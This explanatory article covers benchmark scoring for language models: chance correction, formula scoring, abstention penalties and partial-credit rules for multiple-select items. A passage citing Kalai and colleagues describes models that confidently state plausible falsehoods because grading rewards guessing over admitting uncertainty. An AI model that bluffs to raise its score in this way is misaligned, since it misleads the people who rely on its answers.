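# Partial-credit scoring of multiple-select questions with a consistency penalty, as a remedy for guessing in AI benchmarks

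## What does guessing do to a multiple-choice score?

A multiple-choice question gives the respondent a fixed list of possible answers. Schools have used the format for more than a century. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces it to a 1914 Kansas reading test. AI researchers adopted it because a program can score it instantly, and it became the standard way to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call a fixed set of questions for such comparisons a benchmark. Balepur and colleagues found that 71 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice, as were 79 percent of those on OpenLLM, a public leaderboard.

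Multiple choice has since become less prominent in evaluations of leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that tests AI models, lists nine evaluations in the firm's main index, none of them multiple choice. Two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, now appear there as "legacy". But new multiple-choice tests still appear, and a separate Artificial Analysis index includes the multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, with an option to decline to answer.

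Test designers call a question together with its options an item. A single-answer item has exactly one correct option:

> Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth

The correct option, B, is the key. The other three are distractors, which the writer words to look plausible to someone who does not know. In a multiple-select item the key can hold several options, and the respondent has to find them all:

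> Which of these numbers are prime? (A) 21 (B) 23 (C) 27 (D) 29

Some benchmarks mix single-answer questions with multiple-select questions, where the key is a set of options such as B and D. *MuseBench* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on film, visual art, stage performance and games. Its single-answer items have four to eight options, and its multiple-select items have two to four correct options. It includes multiple-select items mainly because several readings of a scene can be right at once.

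### The chance formula

A respondent who answers at random still gets some items right. Their expected score, called the chance floor, is 1/n for single-answer items with n options, or 25 percent with four options.

Now take a model that knows the answer to a share k of the items and picks blindly on the rest. It gets every item in the first group right. The second group makes up a share 1 − k of the test, and the model gets one in n of those right on average. So:

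observed accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

With four options and k = 0.60, the model earns 0.60 from knowledge and 0.40/4 = 0.10 from luck, and the benchmark reports 0.70. Solving for k runs the calculation backwards:

k = (observed accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

An observed 0.96 on four-option items gives 0.71/0.75, or about 0.947.

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, use the same model of a human examinee, with k as "true knowledge". They collected 21 scoring rules for single-answer items from 258 sources and found that the expected score rises linearly with k under all of them. The rules differ in where the line starts and how steep it is. The calculation assumes that the examinee answers every item, that all items and options are equally hard, and that nothing in the wording gives the key away. Kanzow and colleagues think real examinations probably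 violate these assumptions.

Several AI benchmarks already work backwards from the raw score to correct for guessing. Fan and colleagues report "chance-adjusted accuracy" because the score expected from random guessing on their benchmark ranges from 25 percent on four-option items to 12.5 percent on eight-option items. In 2024 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face made a similar adjustment on its leaderboard, where a score at the random baseline counts as zero, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

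### Who gains from blind guessing

Guessing adds (1 − k)/n to a score, so it adds less as knowledge grows. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and skilled people from outside the field score only 34 percent even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The highest score listed there is 96.3 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula lowers that score by little more than one point, to 95.1 percent.

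The correction gets large at lower scores. The table applies the formula to four scores from *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard by Vals AI, another testing company.

| Model | Observed accuracy | Share known, by the formula | Added by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 93.9% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 53.8% | 38.4% | 15.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37.9% | 17.2% | 20.7 points |
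| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 7.4% | 23.1 points |

GPT-4o's raw score was less than twice GPT-3.5's, but its corrected score was about five times as high. The inflation from guessing depends on how hard the test is for the model, so a strong model's score on a very hard new benchmark is inflated as much as a weak model's score on an old one. For today's best models on GPQA Diamond, the correction would barely change the scores, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores have saturated.

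Guessing can also distort comparisons of cost. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) ranks models by the expected price of one correct answer. A system that guesses on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time and spends almost nothing per attempt, so it can appear very cost-effective. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B guessed at random on GPQA Diamond and on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, its cost per correct answer was artificially low.

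### Smaller gaps and more noise

If the only trouble were a few free points for everyone, rankings would survive it. Guessing does two kinds of damage beyond that.

Guessing shrinks the differences between models' scores. Subtracting the formula for two values of k shows that the gap in observed accuracy is the gap in knowledge times 1 − 1/n. With four options that factor is 0.75, so a ten-point gap in knowledge becomes a 7.5-point gap in accuracy. With two options it becomes a five-point gap.

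Guessing also makes the score vary by chance. With 200 four-option items and k = 0.60 again, the model guesses on 80 items, each with a one-in-four chance of being right. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution with variance 80 × ¼ × ¾ = 15, so the standard deviation is 3.9 items, or about 1.9 percentage points of the total score. *Effect of Chance Success Due to Guessing on Error of Measurement* (Zimmerman and Williams, 1965) gives a shortcut that uses the observed score. The number of wrong answers is divided by the number of options, and the square root of the result is the standard deviation. For 140 right out of 200, that is √(60/4), the same 3.9 items. Zimmerman and Williams call this a minimum because it would remain if every other source of error disappeared.

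The noise also falls as knowledge rises. On the same test, a model with k = 0.95 guesses on ten questions, and its score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. At k = 0.10, the standard deviation is 2.9 points. Weak models therefore get the most inflated and least precise scores.

Together the two effects can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model knows 60 percent of the 200 items and another knows 65 percent. The expected lead is 3.75 points instead of five, and the weaker model will tie or win about 9 percent of the time through lucky guesses alone. Burton and Miller (2000) show in *Why tests are not as simple as a, b or c* that on a shorter exam of 60 four-option questions, a student who knows half the answers has about a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating a student who knows 60 percent.

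In Burton and Miller's example, guessing makes the test noticeably less reliable, but it is not the main reason the test is unreliable. They also account for luck in which questions are asked, since any exam samples a small part of a course. This raises the chance of the weaker student matching or beating the stronger one to about 22 percent. With the luck of the questions but no guessing, the chance would be about 16 percent.

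Rescaling the scores to correct for guessing does not make it easier to tell which of two models is better. On four-option items, it multiplies both the gap between the models and the noise by 4/3, so the better model comes out ahead just as often as before. Using more items, or more options per item, does help.

These numbers may not fully apply to AI, because the binomial calculation treats each guess as a separate random draw, and a language model may choose one letter more often than the others. If the correct answer falls on each of the four letters equally often, a model that can't solve any of the questions and always answers C scores exactly 25 percent. Guessing still inflates its score, but the score doesn't vary by chance.

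### Three things that all get called guessing

So far, "guess" has meant a random pick by a respondent who has no idea of the answer. The education literature, following a 1999 chapter by H. J. Rogers, calls this random guessing and distinguishes it from two other kinds. In informed guessing, the respondent rules out some options and picks from the rest, for instance choosing between B and C after recognizing that A and D are wrong. In cued guessing, the respondent uses no knowledge of the subject and relies on a feature of the options that points to the key, for instance when the correct option is longer and more carefully hedged than the others.

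Royal and Hedgpeth (2013), in *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, tried to separate random guesses from cued and informed ones. They gave 63 questions from a medical school's own exams to 14 office staff with no training in medicine or the life sciences, and after each question asked how the person had arrived at the answer. Random guesses were right about 24 percent of the time, close to chance, while cued and informed guesses were right 45 to 49 percent of the time. The difference is large, though the group was small and the participants labeled their own answers. On questions where they said they had not guessed, they were right only 70 percent of the time.

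A guesser does much worse on carefully edited questions. *Using the CUTLO Procedure to Investigate Guessing* (Royal and O'Neill, 2011) describes four people with doctorates in fields such as psychology and education who took the American certification exam for family doctors. Three of the four scored below every one of 10,818 physicians.

The three kinds of guessing cannot be distinguished by score alone. Suppose three models take a four-option test. The first knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. The second knows no answer outright but can always rule out two options. The third knows nothing about the subject and follows a cue that is right half the time. All three should score 50 percent, and the chance formula gives k = 0.33 for all three, which is correct only for the first.

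It is not obvious that a scoring rule should treat them alike, either, because the second model does know something. Burton and Miller give a medical example: knowing that castor oil doesn't cure a headache has some value, though it is hard to say how much less than knowing to take aspirin. A good rule might give partial credit for elimination and none for a blind guess or an answer picked from a cue.

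A remedy for blind guessing may not stop test-takers from gaining by guessing after they eliminate some options or by following cues. If a wrong answer on a four-option item loses a third of a point, a blind guess is worth nothing on average. But a guess between the last two options is still worth a third of a point on average, and so is following a cue that works half the time. Cues are a particular concern for AI benchmarks because language models can sometimes beat chance when they see the options without the question.

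### The multiple-select formats and the proposed remedy

Multiple-select items come in three formats, which differ in what the respondent has to do and what the instructions reveal. The prime-number question can illustrate all three.

- **Judging each statement true or false.** The respondent says of each of the four numbers whether it is prime. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers, including "none of them".
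- **Marking all that apply.** The respondent marks the primes and leaves the others blank, without knowing how many there are. Most versions do not accept an empty answer, which leaves 15 possibilities.
- **Marking a stated number.** The instructions say that exactly two of the numbers are prime. Only six pairs are possible.

Fan and colleagues use the second format: their instructions tell the model that a question is multiple-select but not how many options are correct.

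A single-answer item with four options allows only four answers, so the full key is harder to match by luck in each of these formats. But if only a perfect answer earns credit, a model that correctly marks 23 but misses 29 gets zero, the same as one that wrongly marks 21 and 27, even though the first answer is better. Partial credit, a score between zero and full marks for a partly right answer, preserves this difference but may again reward guessing.

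Under the proposed remedy, a model is asked to select every correct option instead of one, and it gets partial credit for a partly right answer. It loses points if its selections within one question contradict each other, for example if it marks both "the reaction releases heat" and "the reaction absorbs heat".

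## Can a penalty for wrong answers remove the effect of guessing?

The oldest remedy for guessing takes points away for wrong answers. If a right answer on an item with n options earns one point and a wrong answer costs p points, a blind guess earns on average:

1/n − p(n − 1)/n

Setting this to zero gives p = 1/(n − 1). That is a full point with two options, a third of a point with four, and a quarter with five. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the total score is:

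S = R − W/(n − 1)

Educators call this formula scoring, or correction for guessing. Kanzow and colleagues trace the general formula to a 1924 article by K. J. Holzinger. A version for questions with two options, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, dates from 1920. Plus/minus scoring applies a similar idea to multiple-select items.

A model that gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right and 30 wrong scores 70 − 30/3 = 60. Blind guesses on four options are wrong three times for every time they are right, so 30 wrong guesses suggest about 10 lucky ones, which the formula subtracts.

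This reading assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess. Suppose instead that the model knew 65 answers, firmly held false beliefs on 15 questions, and guessed on the other 20, getting five right by luck. It would again have 70 right and 30 wrong, and the formula would give 60, five fewer than the model knew.

### Why no ranking changes

If a model answers all N items, then W = N − R, and the score depends on R alone:

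S = R − (N − R)/(n − 1) = (nR − N)/(n − 1)

Dividing by N, and writing a for the accuracy R/N, gives:

S/N = (a − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

This is the chance formula again, so deducting points item by item gives the same result as correcting the final percentage. For a fixed n, S increases linearly with accuracy, with slope n/(n − 1), so models rank in the same order by S as by accuracy, and ties remain ties.

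The proof holds only if n is the same for every item. On a test with 100 two-option and 100 five-option questions, one model might get 70 right in each half, 140 in all, while another gets 80 of the two-option questions and 58 of the five-option ones, 138 in all. Formula scoring gives the first model 40 + 62.5 = 102.5 points and the second 60 + 47.5 = 107.5, because it deducts a full point for a mistake in the two-option half and only a quarter of a point in the five-option half. The formula has some use on such tests because, of the 21 rules that Kanzow and colleagues compared, it is the only one under which a given level of knowledge leads to the same expected score whatever the number of options.

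### Partial knowledge still pays

A respondent who can rule out one of four options and picks at random from the other three is right a third of the time. Under formula scoring that is worth on average:

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

Ruling out j of the n options makes a guess worth j/((n − j)(n − 1)) points on average. With four options, a guess is worth 1/9 of a point after ruling out one distractor, 1/3 after two and a full point after all three. A respondent who rules out one distractor on each of 90 such questions therefore gains an average of ten points by guessing.

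This is a crude form of partial credit, because chance decides whether the respondent gains a full point or loses marks. Only respondents who guess can receive it. A cautious student who rules out one option but leaves the question blank gets nothing for the same knowledge.

### When the respondent may decline to answer

The proof above fails when a model leaves questions blank, because W is no longer N − R. Suppose model A knows 60 of 100 four-option questions, guesses on the other 40 and gets ten right. Model B knows 64, guesses on eight and gets two right, and leaves 28 blank. Plain accuracy puts A ahead, 70 to 66, even though B knows more. Formula scoring corrects this, giving B 64 and A 60. B's score also depends less on luck, because each blind guess adds 1/3 to the variance of S. The standard deviation is 3.7 points for A's score and 1.6 for B's.

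The formula gives B no reason to leave a question blank, however. A blind guess and a blank both score zero on average, and a respondent's best option always has at least a 1/n chance of being right. A respondent who only wants the highest expected score can therefore answer every question. If all respondents do this, they are again ranked by accuracy. The penalty has to be larger to make leaving a question blank worthwhile.

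How large depends on how sure a respondent should be before answering. If a wrong answer costs L points, a blank costs nothing and the respondent is right with probability p, answering pays when:

p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L)

If we call this threshold t, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t). Formula scoring is the special case t = 1/n. The table shows the expected score for a random pick from the remaining options on a four-option item.

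| Penalty | Answer only above | Blind guess | One option ruled out | Two options ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.67 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −5.67 | −4.00 |

A penalty of one point makes informed guesses as unattractive as blind ones, unless the respondent has narrowed the choice to two options. This may suit a test of a medical chatbot better than a science exam, since it removes the credit for partial knowledge. Any penalty deters only respondents who know they are unsure. A model that follows a misleading cue with full confidence will still answer and lose the points.

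### Grading that rewards bluffing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models confidently state plausible falsehoods because benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I don't know" earns nothing, while an answer with any chance of being right, however small, earns more on average. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Developers choose and tune their models by these scores, so they end up selecting for guessing.

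Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (They print the penalty for 75 percent as 2, but the rule gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some earlier tests of models also penalized wrong answers, but most of them did so without telling the model. They object that a hidden penalty leaves the developer to guess how cautious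 the model should be. If the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a follow-up article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. SimpleQA has no answer options, so it can show bluffing but not lucky picks from a list.

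Each model answered the questions both directly and with a consistency check, in which it wrote two independent answers and abstained if it judged that they disagreed. The check reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5 and from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers and the scoring applied it, the check raised every model's score, including GPT-5's, which rose from 0.18 to 0.30 per question.

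Stating the penalty in the prompt helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models can adjust their caution to the penalty, but not by enough. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

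### The case for plain right-or-wrong scoring

Penalties have been available for a century, and many education researchers advise against them. Kanzow and colleagues reviewed 21 scoring rules, which award between −3 and +1 points per item. On five-option items, a blind guesser's expected score ranges from −2.2 points to +0.84 points, with the highest score coming from a rule that gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer. The reviewers recommend the simplest rule, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise.

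Their case rests partly on the proof above that a penalty changes no ranking when everyone answers every question. They add that examinees with partial knowledge have to decide whether to guess, so the score reflects their willingness to take risks as well as their knowledge. Courts in some countries, including Germany, may not accept rules that deduct points. An examiner who worries about guessing can raise the pass mark instead. On five-option items, a student who knows half the answers and guesses the rest should get 60 percent right, so an examiner who wants students to know half the answers can set the pass mark at 60 percent.

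One of the 21 rules removes the incentive to guess blindly without deducting points. It gives 1/n of a point for each blank, which is what a blind guess would earn on average. If O is the number of blanks, the score is R + O/n, which is formula scoring on a different scale. Kanzow and colleagues give no separate reason for rejecting this rule.

Philipp Kanzow, one of the reviewers, also worked on *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026), which simulated exams of up to 300 five-option questions. It scored them in three ways: plain right-or-wrong, formula scoring, and one full point off for each mistake. To pass students who know at least half the answers, the pass marks must be 60, 50 and 20 percent respectively. With those marks, the three rules passed and failed exactly the same students. If an examiner instead kept the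 pass mark at 60 percent under all three, students would need to know 60 percent of the answers under formula scoring and 75 percent under the full-point penalty, which would make the exam harder but no better at telling students apart.

Longer exams classified more students correctly. When students' knowledge was spread evenly from nothing to everything, 24 questions were enough to classify 90 percent of them correctly, and 94 questions were enough for 95 percent. When more students were near the pass mark, it took 71 questions to reach 90 percent. Even with 300 questions, a student who knew 45 percent of the answers passed 9 percent of the time.

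Pink and colleagues present the identical results as a consequence of the algebra. Their simulated students answer every question and behave the same under every rule. The simulation therefore shows that a penalty has no effect when applied to the same answers, but it doesn't test how a penalty changes behavior, which is the only way it could help.

### Do these objections apply to models?

Several of the objections to penalties apply only to people. Balepur and colleagues note that penalties are rare in human testing partly because they can make students anxious, and add that "we think it is fine to stress LLMs". A model also has no legal right to a fair exam, and one line in the prompt is enough to tell it the exact penalty.

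The objection about risk is harder to dismiss because models, too, differ in how readily they abstain, so a score with penalties measures both a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer. A student's willingness to answer is a matter of temperament, which the exam isn't meant to measure. But buyers of a model that people will ask for medical or legal advice want to know how readily it answers, and developers can train this behavior. Whether the combined score is a flaw depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure only knowledge.

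### Six scoring schemes on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland, New York University and Nanyang Technological University, is the broadest test of these rules on language models. It covers 31 models, none newer than December 2025, and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The researchers compared plain accuracy with six scoring schemes from education. Each scheme has its own instructions on how the model will earn and lose points.

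The last column of the table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC matches the ranking by accuracy. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Scheme | What the model does | Score per item | Match with accuracy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | Picks one option or abstains | +1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
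| Confidence marking | Picks one option and a confidence level | Low: +1 or 0; medium: +2 or −2; high: +3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| Elimination | Lists the options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors eliminated, or 0 if the key is among them | 0.80 |
| Elimination with penalty | Same | +1/(n − 1) per distractor, −1 for the key | 0.80 |
| Point allocation | Gives each option a probability | Closeness of the probabilities to the truth (Brier score) | 0.86 |
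| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 1 on the first try, falling evenly to 0 on the last | 0.86 |

Any change to a prompt can reorder the models somewhat, so the researchers also reworded the ordinary instructions without changing the scoring. The rankings before and after this paraphrase had a match of 0.93. Negative marking, which is formula scoring with permission to abstain, changed the ranking no more than the paraphrase did. Neither did confidence marking, although it sets real thresholds: medium confidence gives the best expected score once the chance of being correct exceeds 67 percent, and high confidence does above 80 percent. The other four schemes changed the ranking more than the paraphrase did on all three benchmarks.

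The small effect of negative marking is consistent with the algebra for models that rarely abstain. On MMLU, which has four options per question, GPT-5 answered 93.8 percent of questions correctly. The chance formula gives an expected score of 91.7, and GPT-5 scored 92.0 under negative marking. Command-R+, an older Cohere model, abstained more than any other model on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy of 75.1 percent gives an expected score of 66.8, but it scored 61.8. A blind guess scores zero on average under this rule, so a model lowers its expected score when it abstains on questions where it would beat chance. Some of the gap could also come from the new wording, and the results are from a single run.

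GPT models abstained least, making up six of the eight models with the lowest abstention rates on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks. Most models abstained rarely on ARC and MMLU and more often on SuperGPQA, so they can partly detect when a question is hard. Negative marking could still change an individual model's rank considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 15th on MMLU by accuracy, 14th with the reworded prompt and 24th under negative marking.

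Elimination scoring changed the model rankings most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on ARC by accuracy but came 18th when it had to list the wrong options. Llama 3.1 models tended not to rule out any options. This could reflect a gap in their knowledge of why the distractors are wrong, or difficulty following the new answer format. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5 percent of the ARC questions right but scored exactly zero under point allocation, which looks more like unusable output than lack of knowledge.

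The schemes that change rankings do not necessarily curb guessing. Under elimination scoring without a penalty, a model that crosses out two of four options at random keeps the correct answer half the time and then earns two thirds of a point, so it averages 1/3, compared with 1/4 for an ordinary blind guess. Under answer until correct, a blind guesser averages half a point. Only elimination scoring with a penalty reduces the average score for random crossing-out to zero.

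The researchers compared each scheme's ranking of models with that of LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the models whose replies they prefer. Answer until correct often matched the users' ranking best. In a follow-up on ARC with a subset of the models, its match with the Arena was 0.86, against 0.79 for plain accuracy. A simpler variant, in which the model reviews its own answer once, reached 0.89. Both schemes probably match the Arena well because users value a model that can correct itself, an ability that has little to do with lucky guesses. Answer until correct also needs much more input, because every retry is a new prompt. On SuperGPQA, the median input grew from about 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to about 45,700.

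## How can a multiple-select answer earn partial credit?

The scoring rules described so far apply to items with one correct option. When the key contains several, a respondent can err by leaving out a correct option or by marking a distractor. Partial-credit rules differ mainly in how much each kind of mistake lowers the score.

Suppose an item has n options, of which c are correct and d are distractors, and a respondent marks x of the correct options and y of the distractors. The table gives six scoring rules in these terms and applies each to two answers to an item with options A to D and the key {A, C}. The answer {A} omits C, while {A, C, D} includes both correct options and the distractor D.

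| Rule | Score | {A} | {A, C, D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if x = c and y = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share judged correctly | (x + d − y)/n | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Plus/minus | (x − y)/c, or 0 if that is negative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gaokao-style | x/c if y = 0, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | x/(c + y) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ladder | 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 for zero to four correct judgements | 0.50 | 0.50 |

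Exact match gives both answers zero, although each contains only one mistake. The share judged correctly treats every option as a true-or-false question, so a respondent who marks only A scores three out of four for being right about A, B and D and wrong about C. Plus/minus scoring adds a point for each correct option marked and subtracts one for each distractor marked, but an item's score cannot fall below zero. The Jaccard index, a general measure of the overlap between two sets, divides the number of options in both the answer and the key by the number in either. The ladder, which comes from a Vietnamese exam, also counts correct judgements but gives little credit until nearly all of them are right.

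The Gaokao-style rule is named after China's university entrance exam. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use it in *MULTI*, a benchmark of about 18,000 questions, most of them from Chinese exams. The benchmark includes 2,143 multiple-select questions with three to 13 options each. They award one point per correct option and don't divide by c, so questions with more correct options are worth more. Multiple-select questions make up 12 percent of the benchmark but carry 26 percent of its points.

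### Which mistakes cost most

If the score is the share of options judged correctly, leaving out a correct option or marking a distractor lowers it by 1/n. Under plus/minus scoring, either mistake lowers the score by 1/c, which is more unless every option is correct. In the example, each mistake loses a quarter of a point under the first method and half a point under plus/minus scoring.

Scoring by the share of options judged correctly is lenient because it also gives credit for every distractor left unmarked. Adding a distractor that nobody would choose therefore raises every imperfect score. Tarasowa and Auer give the example of a student who finds one of two correct options and marks nothing else (*Balanced Scoring Method for Multiple-mark Questions*). The student scores 0.80 if the item has five options and 0.83 if it has six. A blank answer to the five-option item scores 0.60.

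Plus/minus scoring gives no credit for leaving distractors unmarked, but its minimum of zero hides some differences between answers. The answer {A, D} contains one correct option and {B, D} contains none, yet both score zero. The share of options judged correctly is 0.50 for {A, D} and 0 for {B, D}, and the Jaccard index is 0.33 and 0. Once an answer's plus/minus score has fallen to zero, marking more distractors doesn't lower it.

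One variant of plus/minus scoring, which Tarasowa and Auer trace to a 1979 article by M. Morgan, subtracts 1/d for each distractor marked instead of 1/c. A respondent who marks every option gains one point and loses one point, for a score of zero. The penalty for one mistake depends on the number of distractors, so it is half a point if there are two and a third of a point if there are three. Tarasowa and Auer consider the half-point penalty needlessly high, because one wrong selection can cancel the credit for a correct one.

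One proposed rule penalizes only respondents who mark more options than the key contains. The basic score is x/c, where x is the number of correct options marked and c is the number in the key. Each mark beyond c subtracts 1/d, where d is the number of incorrect options. If the key is {A, C} and there are two incorrect options, {A, C, D}, {A} and {A, D} all earn 0.50. A respondent who knows only one of the correct options can therefore guess the second without losing points, so the rule is an odd choice for a test meant to discourage guessing.

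Plus/minus scoring weighs a wrong mark and a missed option equally, whereas the Gaokao-style rule penalizes the wrong mark more and the Jaccard index penalizes it less. Suppose the key holds three options, and a respondent is sure of two and is considering a third mark. Under plus/minus scoring, the third mark raises the expected score if it has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. Under the Gaokao-style rule the chance must exceed 67 percent, because a wrong mark reduces the score from 0.67 to 0. Under the Jaccard index it need only exceed 33 percent, because a wrong mark lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.50, while a right one raises it to 1. The Gaokao-style rule therefore suits questions where including a wrong option is dangerous, such as which drugs are safe to combine, and the Jaccard index suits those where missing a correct option is worse.

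The ladder deducts 0.50 points for the first mistake on an item, 0.25 for the second, 0.15 for the third and 0.10 for the last. A respondent who makes two mistakes on one item and none on the next earns 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 points, while a respondent who makes one mistake on each earns 0.50 + 0.50 = 1. Scoring by the share of options judged correctly gives both respondents 1.5, and exact match gives the first 1 and the second 0. The ladder is a compromise that gives some credit for a partly correct answer but still favors respondents who get whole items right.

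These rules can change how models rank, whereas formula scoring cannot if every question is answered and all questions have the same number of options. If one model always leaves out one of two correct options, and another always selects both plus one distractor, they tie under plus/minus scoring. The first scores higher under the Gaokao-style rule, and the second scores higher under the Jaccard index.

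### Deriving a rule from axioms

All six rules look reasonable, and examples alone don't settle which is best. In 2006, Frandsen and Schwartzbach instead listed the properties a scoring rule ought to have and looked for a formula that satisfied them. *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* (Danvy and Rasmussen, 2016) restates and revises their work. Each item has only one correct option, but the respondent may mark several, so the number of marks shows how far they have narrowed the choice.

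The original axioms, in words, are:

- Marking no options or all options scores zero.
- Of two answers with the same number of marks, the one that includes the correct option scores more.
- Extra marks never raise the score, unless one of them is the correct option.
- If a respondent includes the correct option in each of two questions, the two scores add up to the score on a single combined question, whose options are all the pairs of options from the two.
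- Marking options at random scores zero on average.

The fourth axiom does most of the work. Two four-option questions with one mark each are equivalent to one 16-option question with one mark. The scores must therefore add when the numbers of options multiply, and the function that turns multiplication into addition is the logarithm. For an answer that marks m of n options, including the correct one:

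S = log(n/m)

A random answer with m marks includes the correct option with probability m/n. For the average to be zero, an answer that misses the correct option must score:

S = −(m/(n − m)) × log(n/m)

The table shows the result for a four-option item, scaled so that a perfect answer is worth one point.

| Options marked | Correct option included | Correct option missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
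| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | (impossible) |

When a respondent marks only one option, this is formula scoring. It differs for respondents with partial knowledge, because someone who has ruled out two options can mark the other two and get half a point for certain, whereas guessing one of them would earn a third of a point on average.

Danvy and Rasmussen drew on ten years of using the scheme to examine more than 1,000 first-year university students. One problem they found is that the scheme weights questions unequally. The maximum score is log n, so a 16-option question counts twice as much as a four-option one, whether or not it matters more. Their revision scores every question as if it had as many options as the question with the most options in the exam, which makes the maximum scores equal. The examiner can then multiply any question's score by a chosen weight.

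With equal weights, however, guessing gains points on average on questions with fewer options. Suppose the longest question has eight options. A wrong single mark then loses one seventh of a point on every question, including those with four options, where the penalty must be one third of a point to cancel out lucky guesses. A blind mark on a four-option question earns 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/7 = 1/7 of a point on average. The revised rule therefore satisfies the last axiom only if all questions have the same number of options.

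Danvy and Rasmussen also worried that the total doesn't show how a student earned it. On 100 five-option questions, a student who gets 70 exactly right and leaves the rest blank scores 70 percent. Another student scores within a point of that by getting 50 exactly right, marking two options including the correct one on 20 more, and marking three including the correct one on the last 30. Their second addition is a cap on how many options a student can mark per question, and an answer that exceeds it scores zero. With a cap of one, the second student falls to 50 percent.

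They don't regard the axioms as final. They point out that marking every option is not obviously the same as marking none, and giving it a different score leads to a different formula. Their revision also doesn't cover answer keys with several correct options, which they say would need a new model.

In *Axiomatic Approach to Multiple-Choice Question Scoring*, Csaba proves that some attractive scoring requirements conflict for items with several correct options. Suppose an examiner wants the lowest possible score to be zero, a blank answer to get that score, and marking a distractor to always lower the score. A respondent who marks only one distractor must then score less than zero, which the first requirement forbids.

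Each rule has a drawback. Scoring by the share of options judged correctly gives credit for blank answers. Plus/minus scoring without a minimum allows negative scores. With a minimum of zero, further mistakes go unpenalized once the score reaches zero. Csaba prefers the minimum of zero because a respondent who answers incorrectly then scores no lower than one who skips the question.

For ease of explanation, Csaba also adopts the axiom that the value of each mark doesn't depend on the other marks, which makes scores easier for respondents to predict. This axiom, too, is incompatible with the rest. Marking only distractors has to score zero, and marking exactly the key has to score one. If the correct options are worth the same whatever else the respondent marks, then marking every option also scores one, so marking the distractors doesn't lower the score.

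Plus/minus scoring satisfies a weaker version that applies only while scores are positive, whether it subtracts 1/c or 1/d for a distractor. The Jaccard index does not satisfy it. In the example item, adding D lowers the Jaccard score by 0.17 if the respondent has marked only A, and by 0.33 if the respondent has marked A and C.

Csaba also shows that no rule can reward correct marks and still make every random mark lose points on average. If a respondent is undecided about only one option and it happens to be correct, marking it on a coin flip can only raise the score. A rule can keep guessing from gaining points on average over many items, but not in every situation.

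### How much the choice of rule matters in practice

Evidence from real exams taken by people shows that the scoring method has a large effect on scores but only a small effect on how well a test distinguishes between examinees.

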